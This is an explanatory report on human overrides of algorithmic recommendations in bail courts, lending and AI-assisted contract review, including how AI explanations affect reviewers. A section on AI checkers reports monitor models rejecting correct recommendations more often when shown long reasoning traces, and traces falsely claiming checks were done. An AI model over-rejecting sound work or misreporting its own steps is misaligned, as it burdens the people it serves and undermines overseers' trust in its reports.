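Mistakes in contracts take much longer to show. In the Boston intensive care units, researchers could look for injuries during the same hospital stay. A bad liability cap does no damage unless something goes wrong, perhaps years later, and most such caps never matter. A legal department that waited for disputes would have few cases to learn from.

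## Judges and lenders: checking overrides against later outcomes

An override log records that a reviewer disagreed with a suggestion, but only later events can show whether the reviewer was right. Bail courts and lenders usually learn the outcome, while contract departments seldom do, so bail and lending are the best places to test whether people's overrides improve on an algorithm. The evidence here comes from those fields and a few others, and none comes from contract review.

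### 62 bail judges and one algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's software added up points for facts such as age at first arrest and previous convictions, and gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for a new arrest and one for missing court. It recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, and release for everyone else.

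The judges saw the scores in a short report and could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 18% of recommendations overall, jailing 12% of the defendants the software would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have jailed.

The law gave these judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) low. That makes a bad decision easy to define, but only bad releases show up in the records. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court.

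Judges also differ in how many defendants they release. A lenient judge releases more risky defendants and will see more misconduct, even if the judge is excellent at telling who is risky. Comparing raw misconduct rates would make lenient judges look bad at assessing risk.

Angelova and colleagues avoided both problems because the city's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Their method has three steps.

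1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cut-off, and estimate how many would have misbehaved if the court had released every one of them. Some judges released nearly everyone in this group, so their results come close to the answer. To get the rest of the way, plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
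2. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used. Then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.
3. Count how many judges did better and worse than the algorithm, after correcting for luck in the cases each judge happened to get.

The comparison in step 2 is a subtraction:

Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

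Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them misbehave, a rate of 17.5%. The algorithm would instead release the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If only 10 of those would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate is 12.5% and Δ is 5 percentage points. A judge who prefers to release more people but ranks them as the algorithm does has a Δ of zero.

### Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm

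Overrides made decisions less accurate for 90% of the judges (Δ > 0), while the other 10% beat the algorithm. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but that estimate is uncertain (standard error of 14 points).

The judges also seem to have jailed defendants who were, on average, less likely to misbehave than those they released. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, but an estimated 14.7% would have done so if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, about 9% of those they jailed would have misbehaved. This calculation is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change the result a lot.

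Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent arrests and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the weaker judges' performance can't be explained by their having a different goal, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. These judges also did not seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, which the researchers measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and the judges who beat it on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

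The method evaluates judges rather than single overrides, and it needs a lot of data. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered the estimates too imprecise to assess any one judge reliably. But the differences between judges were real. Judges who were predicted from the first half of the data to be one point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half.

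### What the better judges knew

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, sex, political party and a law degree did not predict who would do well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so their use of information outside the score helped, while the weaker judges did worse than their model.

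The weaker judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They also overreacted to news. When police arrested a released defendant from an unrelated case for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

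Haddad's email about the three-year term is useful outside information. A lawyer who insists on a lower cap because another customer sued last week may be making the same mistake as the weaker judges. If the log includes reasons, a company can see which outside facts its reviewers rely on and give the useful ones to the tool. Angelova and colleagues suggest doing this for bail, and regularly telling judges about the released defendants who went on to misbehave.

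Public scrutiny did not produce the same benefit. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so scrutiny altered the judges' decisions without making them more accurate. This is a reason not to expect too much from telling contract reviewers that someone will read the log.

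### Kentucky: a reason in a few words

In June 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants whose checklist score indicated low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but this could be as simple as saying "flight risk" to a court officer over the phone, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025).

In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac report that the median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The share of defendants released rose by four percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the default. Stevenson found that more than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020).

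Polish clerks worked under a similar rule and rarely disagreed. The threshold model from the discussion of job centres may explain the difference. A judge needed only a few spoken words to override a recommendation, while a clerk had to type a justification. A judge also had more to lose by accepting a bad recommendation, because the public may blame them if a released defendant commits a crime.

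Albright's study shows that the default still had a substantial effect. Kentucky's judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. High-risk defendants got no recommendation and served as the comparison. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this rise occurred because the new law made judges consider the risk level, which they had ignored in roughly a fifth of earlier cases. Allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase to the recommendation itself in cases close to the high-risk threshold. That figure includes any effect of the duty to give a reason, which began with the same law and applied to the same cases.

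These findings are compatible with Stevenson's because a large relative increase from a low starting point can still leave most recommendations unfollowed. The studies also measured different outcomes. Albright counted decisions not to require money, whereas Stevenson and Doleac counted people who left jail, and some defendants would have paid and gone home anyway.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the state had recommended release. A contract tool could protect reviewers in the same way, since a lawyer who accepts a bad redline can say that it came from the approved playbook.

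Albright found that judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same level of risk. A judge could record "flight risk" as the reason in either case, so the pattern is visible only when someone compares many decisions about similar people. Neither Albright's study nor Stevenson's tests whether Kentucky's overrides were right, which would require solving the same missing-data problem as in the mid-Atlantic city.

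### Credit scores: overrides on both sides of the cut-off

Lenders have monitored overrides for decades. A bank that uses credit scores sets a cut-off, approves most applicants above it and refuses most below it. The FDIC, the agency that insures US deposits, distinguishes two kinds of override in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a guide for bank examiners.

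| | What the lender does | What the lender learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Low-side override | Approves an applicant below the cut-off | Whether the borrower repays |
| High-side override | Refuses an applicant above the cut-off | Usually nothing |

Lenders can easily check low-side overrides, in which a loan officer approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off. Suppose 5% of borrowers who scored just above the cut-off default. If 4% of the low-side overrides default, loan officers are finding good borrowers whom the score missed. If 12% default, the officers are being too generous. A lender that gives each override a reason code can make the same comparison for each reason. It might find that "long-standing customer" predicts repayment and "explained late payments" does not, and stop accepting the second reason.

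High-side overrides leave the same gap in outcome data as decisions to jail a defendant, since an applicant who never gets the loan cannot repay it. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes how some large lenders filled this gap by briefly approving every applicant, with low credit limits for those they would normally have refused. The lenders got the missing information but took on some small bad debts.

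FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read override reports and track loan performance, and assess whether overrides have made the bank's loans riskier. It warns that a bank with very many overrides effectively has no cut-off and can no longer tell whether its scoring system works. It accepts a temporary rise in overrides while staff learn to trust a new system. Accepting a similar rise would also be reasonable after a legal department changes vendors.

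Some banks have treated 10% as the limit for override rates. According to a trade question-and-answer page on BankersOnline, this is "the word on the street" about examiners, but the figure is not in their written procedures. A fixed limit would be a poor rule for contracts, because the right override rate depends on how often the tool is wrong.

Examiners also worry about discrimination. In an example from BankersOnline, a loan officer overrides a refusal for a 37-year-old white man whom the officer knows, but might not do so for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score. Each decision could have a plausible reason, so the unfairness would show only when the decisions were compared, as with bail in Kentucky.

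General US guidance on models has recently become less specific about overrides. In a 1997 bulletin, the regulator of national banks warned that excessive overrides could undermine a scoring model (OCC, 1997). It withdrew the bulletin in April 2026, when the banking agencies issued new joint guidance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the joint text, does not mention overrides. It advises banks to compare models' outputs with real outcomes, and to use those comparisons to judge the quality of expert opinion when a model relies heavily on it.

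The new guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, so a large bank that uses a language model to review contracts would have to decide for itself how to monitor overrides. The agencies do plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

### Does the power to override help?

Results from other fields are mixed. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, gave some US lenders a slider for adjusting the output of an AI credit model, and found that this discretion improved lending decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer whose buyers could override an automated tool. The overrides lowered profits on average but raised them for products whose sales were still growing, plausibly because past sales are a poor guide to a new product and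 a buyer's own knowledge is therefore more useful.

Angelova and colleagues also mention a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. In another study they mention, doctors departed from guidelines on a heart condition, and differences between patients mostly did not justify the departures. But they also mention that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not fit.

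Together with the bail results, these studies suggest that overrides help when the reviewer knows something relevant that the tool does not. For contracts, that would favour giving reviewers more freedom to override on unusual deals than on standard ones. This is an inference from other fields, so a legal department should test it before relying on it.

Letting people override recommendations can also do harm if they do it badly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people complete an online prediction task. Participants chose whether to take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another, equally accurate participant. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and that share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation.

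But participants were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, which is when stepping in would have helped most. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human oversight made people more willing to use the algorithm and made their decisions less accurate. A company that adds a "modify" button to persuade sceptical lawyers to use a tool may therefore increase its use without getting better contracts.

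### Why contracts are harder to check

Angelova and colleagues' method requires near-random assignment and a measurable goal, and contract departments normally have neither. Managers give difficult contracts to senior lawyers, so a senior lawyer with more disputes may just have had harder work. A contract also has several goals. A lower liability cap protects the supplier, but it may cost it a third year of revenue.

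Even with random assignment, there would be too few outcomes to grade each lawyer reliably. The average bail judge saw about 80 cases of misconduct, and that was not enough. If a lawyer decides on 600 liability caps and 1% of them ever matter in a dispute, that makes six outcomes, some of them years after the lawyer has left.

Wording that a reviewer rejects also never takes effect. If the retailer claims $550,000 in 2028, the supplier can calculate that a 12-month cap would have saved it $250,000. But it cannot observe whether the retailer would have signed with that cap, or for how long a term. Briefly approving everyone, as lenders did, would be reckless here because the company would have to sign contracts with uncapped liability to see what happens.

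A company can check overrides of some clauses against outcomes sooner than others. A wrong renewal date or payment term, for example, can cause trouble within a year, and the finance department will probably notice. The company could start with those clauses, though a reviewer who handles dates well may still be bad at indemnities.

### Three substitutes for outcomes

In a **blind second review**, a second lawyer decides on the same clause without knowing what the first one did. The second lawyer should also form a view before seeing the AI's suggestion, since otherwise both may follow the same bad advice. The sample has to include accepted suggestions. Re-reading 100 acceptances by each of the imaginary reviewers from the discussion of override rates should turn up about three missed errors for Reviewer A and ten for Reviewer B.

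The second lawyer needs the same facts Haddad had. With only the contract and the playbook, the second lawyer would probably mark Haddad's rejection as wrong. He or she should therefore see the director's email, but not the log entry, which would reveal the decision.

Agreement does not prove that either lawyer is right. If each is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time. When they disagree, the first lawyer is wrong only half the time, so a third person has to settle the disagreement. Lawyers trained in the same department may also share blind spots. The FDIC gives a similar warning about benchmarking, which compares a model with an alternative before borrowers have had time to default. A difference between the two results gives an early signal but does not show which is wrong.

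A company that plants flawed suggestions in the review queue knows the right answers in advance, which it wouldn't with a second review. It has to plant a fair number to measure the catch rate precisely. Even with 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 14 has a catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Planting all 20 in one week would make reviewers unusually suspicious, so it is better to spread them over months. The company must remove every planted error before it sends out the draft, and it should also score how reviewers handle sound suggestions.

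The choice of planted errors matters as much as their number. The annotation experiment suggests that reviewers who catch a misspelt party name may miss a redline that misapplies a definition. Planted errors also mostly test what a reviewer can find in the document. The better bail judges stood out for using information from elsewhere, and a company would have to invent emails and past deals to test that.

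The log can record whether the other side accepted the wording, how many rounds the negotiation took and what the parties signed. These results arrive in weeks and come from real deals. They can also show whether some of the reasons reviewers give were right. For example, if the contract Haddad negotiated runs for one year instead of three, the supplier gave up the lower cap for nothing.

But a reviewer can get good negotiation results by conceding too much. The other side will quickly accept a weak clause, and a tough one may be worth the delay it causes. Tracking these results is therefore most useful for checking reviewers' predictions about the other side. If reviewers often reject a redline on payment terms because "customers never agree to 30 days", the company could send the AI's wording anyway in a random fifth of low-value deals. If half of those customers agree, the reviewers have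 been conceding too early. This would be an affordable version of the lenders' experiment, but it would only test what customers will sign.

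## Showing the reviewer the AI's reasoning

Entry 412 in the supplier's log includes the tool's rationale for its redline, which helps an auditor trace the suggestion later. The lawyer also sees the rationale during the review, which could help them reject more bad redlines and fewer good ones. Most of the experiments below found that explanations changed how often people followed the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes, though none of the experiments used contracts.

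### Professors, teachers and highlighted words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It got six wrong, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

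One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw the words behind each recommendation highlighted in colour, and these words were all relevant to the task, such as "research" and "students". A third group saw highlighted words that were linked to gender, such as "she" and "husband". The researchers had trained a separate model on each vocabulary and chosen biographies on which the two models agreed, so all three groups received the same recommendations.

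*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from De-Arteaga's university, reports that participants who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw task-related words highlighted. The participants shown gendered words suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. Accuracy was 58.0% with gendered words, 56.9% with task-related words and 59.5% with no highlighting, and the differences were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been 57% accurate.

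Participants' ratings of the AI's fairness predicted how often they overrode it, but not how accurately. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%. Both correct and wrong overrides were more common among participants who gave lower ratings.

Highlighting gendered words did spread the errors more evenly between men and women. Without highlighting, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male professors. With gendered words highlighted, the gap was 9.7 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. A company that measured only the gap could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had learned to spot the AI's errors.

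A rationale that mentions a customer's nationality should likewise worry a lawyer, but the redline beside it could still be sound. The lawyer would have to judge the redline separately and report the rationale as a fault in the tool.

Reviewers may also avoid explanations that could make their work harder. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people used an AI's predictions to make lending decisions. They overrode profitable recommendations more often when the explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A lawyer under pressure to close deals might similarly not open a "Show reasoning" panel.

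### Two reasons a reviewer might reject more

Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell good from bad as separate from the readiness to reject. It models the reviewer as privately scoring how suspicious each suggestion looks and rejecting everything above a threshold. Flawed suggestions tend to score higher than sound ones, but the scores overlap.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of flawed and sound suggestions. The criterion, written c, is the position of the line above which the reviewer rejects a suggestion. A reviewer who lowers the line catches more flawed suggestions but also rejects more sound ones. To catch more flawed suggestions and reject fewer sound ones, the reviewer needs greater sensitivity.

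If H is the share of flawed suggestions the reviewer rejects and F is the share of sound ones, the usual formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejecting, and a positive c towards accepting.

The formulas distinguish Reviewer A from Reviewer B, even though both override 8% of suggestions. The third row shows what would happen if A became more suspicious without getting better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones.

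| | Flawed suggestions rejected | Sound suggestions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 70% | 1.1% | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Reviewer B | 8% | 8% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Reviewer A, more suspicious | 92% | 8% | 2.8 | 0 |

Across 1,000 suggestions, the more suspicious A would miss 22 fewer errors but make 62 more wrong overrides. A's accuracy would fall from 96% to 92%, but the change would still be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about three times as much harm as a wrong override.

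In these terms, the gendered highlighting lowered the line. It made people readier to reject without helping them tell which recommendations were wrong.

### Persuasive rationales and "productive overrides"

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to an innovation competition, which produced 3,002 decisions. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and the entries came from a 2024 global health challenge run with MIT Solve, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

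In a 2026 version of the paper, the term for a correct override, as defined in the grid above, is "productive override". Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes that version's conclusion that rationales suppress productive overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI in roughly 75% of decisions, whether or not they saw a rationale. People who never saw the recommendations made the same choice as the AI 54% of the time. The rationale mattered most when the AI recommended rejecting an entry. Evaluators who read one followed more of these recommendations, including wrong ones, and so rejected more entries that a panel of four experts would have passed. These wrong rejections count as missed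 AI errors.

The two versions differ on how much harm the rationales did. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and adding a rationale brought no further improvement. In the passages Wright quotes from the later version, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Neither version suggests that adding a rationale improves decisions. Both measure quality by the panel's opinion, since nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed.

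A contract tool that recommends deleting a clause or cancelling a service could have the same effect. If the VA tool's one-sentence explanations had been more fluent, they could have given a busy official a ready-made argument for ending the ceiling-lift contract without adding any information about the lifts.

### When explanations improve overall accuracy

An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong.

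If those effects held for a contract tool that made 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them flawed, explanations would prevent about 39 wrong overrides and cause reviewers to miss about five more errors. The company would gain unless a missed error cost more than eight times as much as a wrong override. A missed error in a liability cap could easily cost that much, but one in a payment date probably couldn't.

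In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations also increased the overall odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that people read the explanation instead of checking what it explains. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing AI advice on shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They did not accept significantly more or less of the advice.

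The most encouraging result comes from an experiment by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In it, 80 people answered ten questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5% right. The group that saw explanations recovered from 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 35.0% for a group that saw its answers and its estimated chance of being right.

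On visual puzzles, the same researchers found the opposite pattern. People shown written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people shown probabilities. Each group had only about 20 people, and the differences in recovery across groups were not quite statistically significant.

The LSAT explanations may have worked better because the evidence was in front of the reader. If the AI wrote that an argument confused correlation with cause, the reader could reread the passage to check. Checking a verbal account of a visual pattern takes more work. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, researcher Helena Vasconcelos similarly says that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation between their experiments,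 so they cannot confirm that having the evidence at hand caused the difference.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

A company could have a second model check each redline before a lawyer sees it. The second model might also receive the first one's "trace", a written list of the steps it supposedly took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such traces affect AI checkers.

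The researchers built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. Each task included a request with several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with reasonable prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommended a restaurant that either met every requirement or failed exactly one. Five language models then accepted or rejected the recommendations, producing 4,551 usable judgments.

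The recommendation came with no reasoning trace, a four-step summary, or a detailed account that went through every requirement. A fourth version added a claim to have re-examined one specific requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, it broke that requirement, so the claim was false. In half of the judgments, each review also had a label naming the restaurant it described.

The traces did not make the models miss errors. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, and in 98% of those rejections they named the requirement that the restaurant did not meet. But three of the models rejected many more correct recommendations when the trace was longer.

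| Correct recommendations rejected | No trace, no labels | Longest trace, no labels | No trace, labels | Longest trace, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, average sensitivity across all five models stayed about the same (d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7), but the criterion moved from −0.9 to −1.6, meaning the models had become more suspicious. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Two of the five, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed much less. Better models may therefore avoid the problem, though two models from one developer are weak evidence for that.

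The labels helped because many wrong rejections came from not knowing which restaurant a review was about. The models gave this reason for about 60% of wrong rejections without labels and for none with labels. A contract tool could cause the same confusion by collecting every passage on liability in one panel without marking which came from the current draft and which from last year's agreement. Labels did not remove the effect of longer traces. With labels, the models often rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met a requirement.

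Unnecessary rejections create work for the people the checker is meant to help. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10% of recommendations were wrong, the figure would be about 135 at the same rates. A company could avoid much of this extra work by giving the checker the redline, the labelled clause and the playbook rule, but not the first model's account of its own work. It should also test the checker on redlines known to be sound, because a test using only faulty redlines would give a perfect score to a checker that rejects everything.

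The finding that traces did not hide errors applies only when the checker can see the evidence against the recommendation. Chen and colleagues always showed the review that exposed the error, and they leave cases with hidden evidence to future research. Without that review, nothing on screen would contradict a false claim to have checked the price. The checker might believe the claim and miss the error, or reject the recommendation because the claim could not be confirmed.

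The redline that Haddad rejected is a case of hidden evidence. A second lawyer who had not seen the director's email would probably approve the redline, and so would a second model with only the contract and the playbook.

### A rationale or a source

A contract tool can show a written rationale, a link to the text it relied on, or both. The link lets the reviewer check part of the rationale. The invented examples below show how much Haddad could check.

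| Shown beside the redline | What Haddad can check |
|---|---|
| "This cap exposes the company to excessive risk and departs from best practice." | Almost nothing, because the statement names no fact or rule |
| "The cap exceeds the preferred position", with links to clause 11.2 and playbook rule 3 | Whether the clause allows 24 months and the rule prefers 12 |
| "I have confirmed that no other agreement affects this cap." | Nothing on the screen; Haddad would have to search the company's emails and contracts |

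Reviewers can use the links in the second row to spot a misread clause or an outdated rule. These links probably resemble the LSAT passages, or the quotations in Worledge and colleagues' experiment, more than the rationales in the innovation competition. But a redline can be wrong even when its links work, as Haddad's case shows. A link to clause 11.2 also would not show the reviewer an exception in clause 14 that the tool had overlooked.

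A sensible layout would put the clause and the playbook rule beside the redline and keep any longer rationale behind a button. The reviewer could then read the contract before the argument for changing it. This layout is an inference from the other fields, so a company should check that it does not make reviewers miss more errors or reject more sound redlines.

The log should store the rationale as the text the reviewer saw, not as a record of how the model worked, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model's account of its steps may not match what it did. The software can separately record which documents it sent to the model. For the liability cap, that list would show an auditor that the software did not send the director's email.
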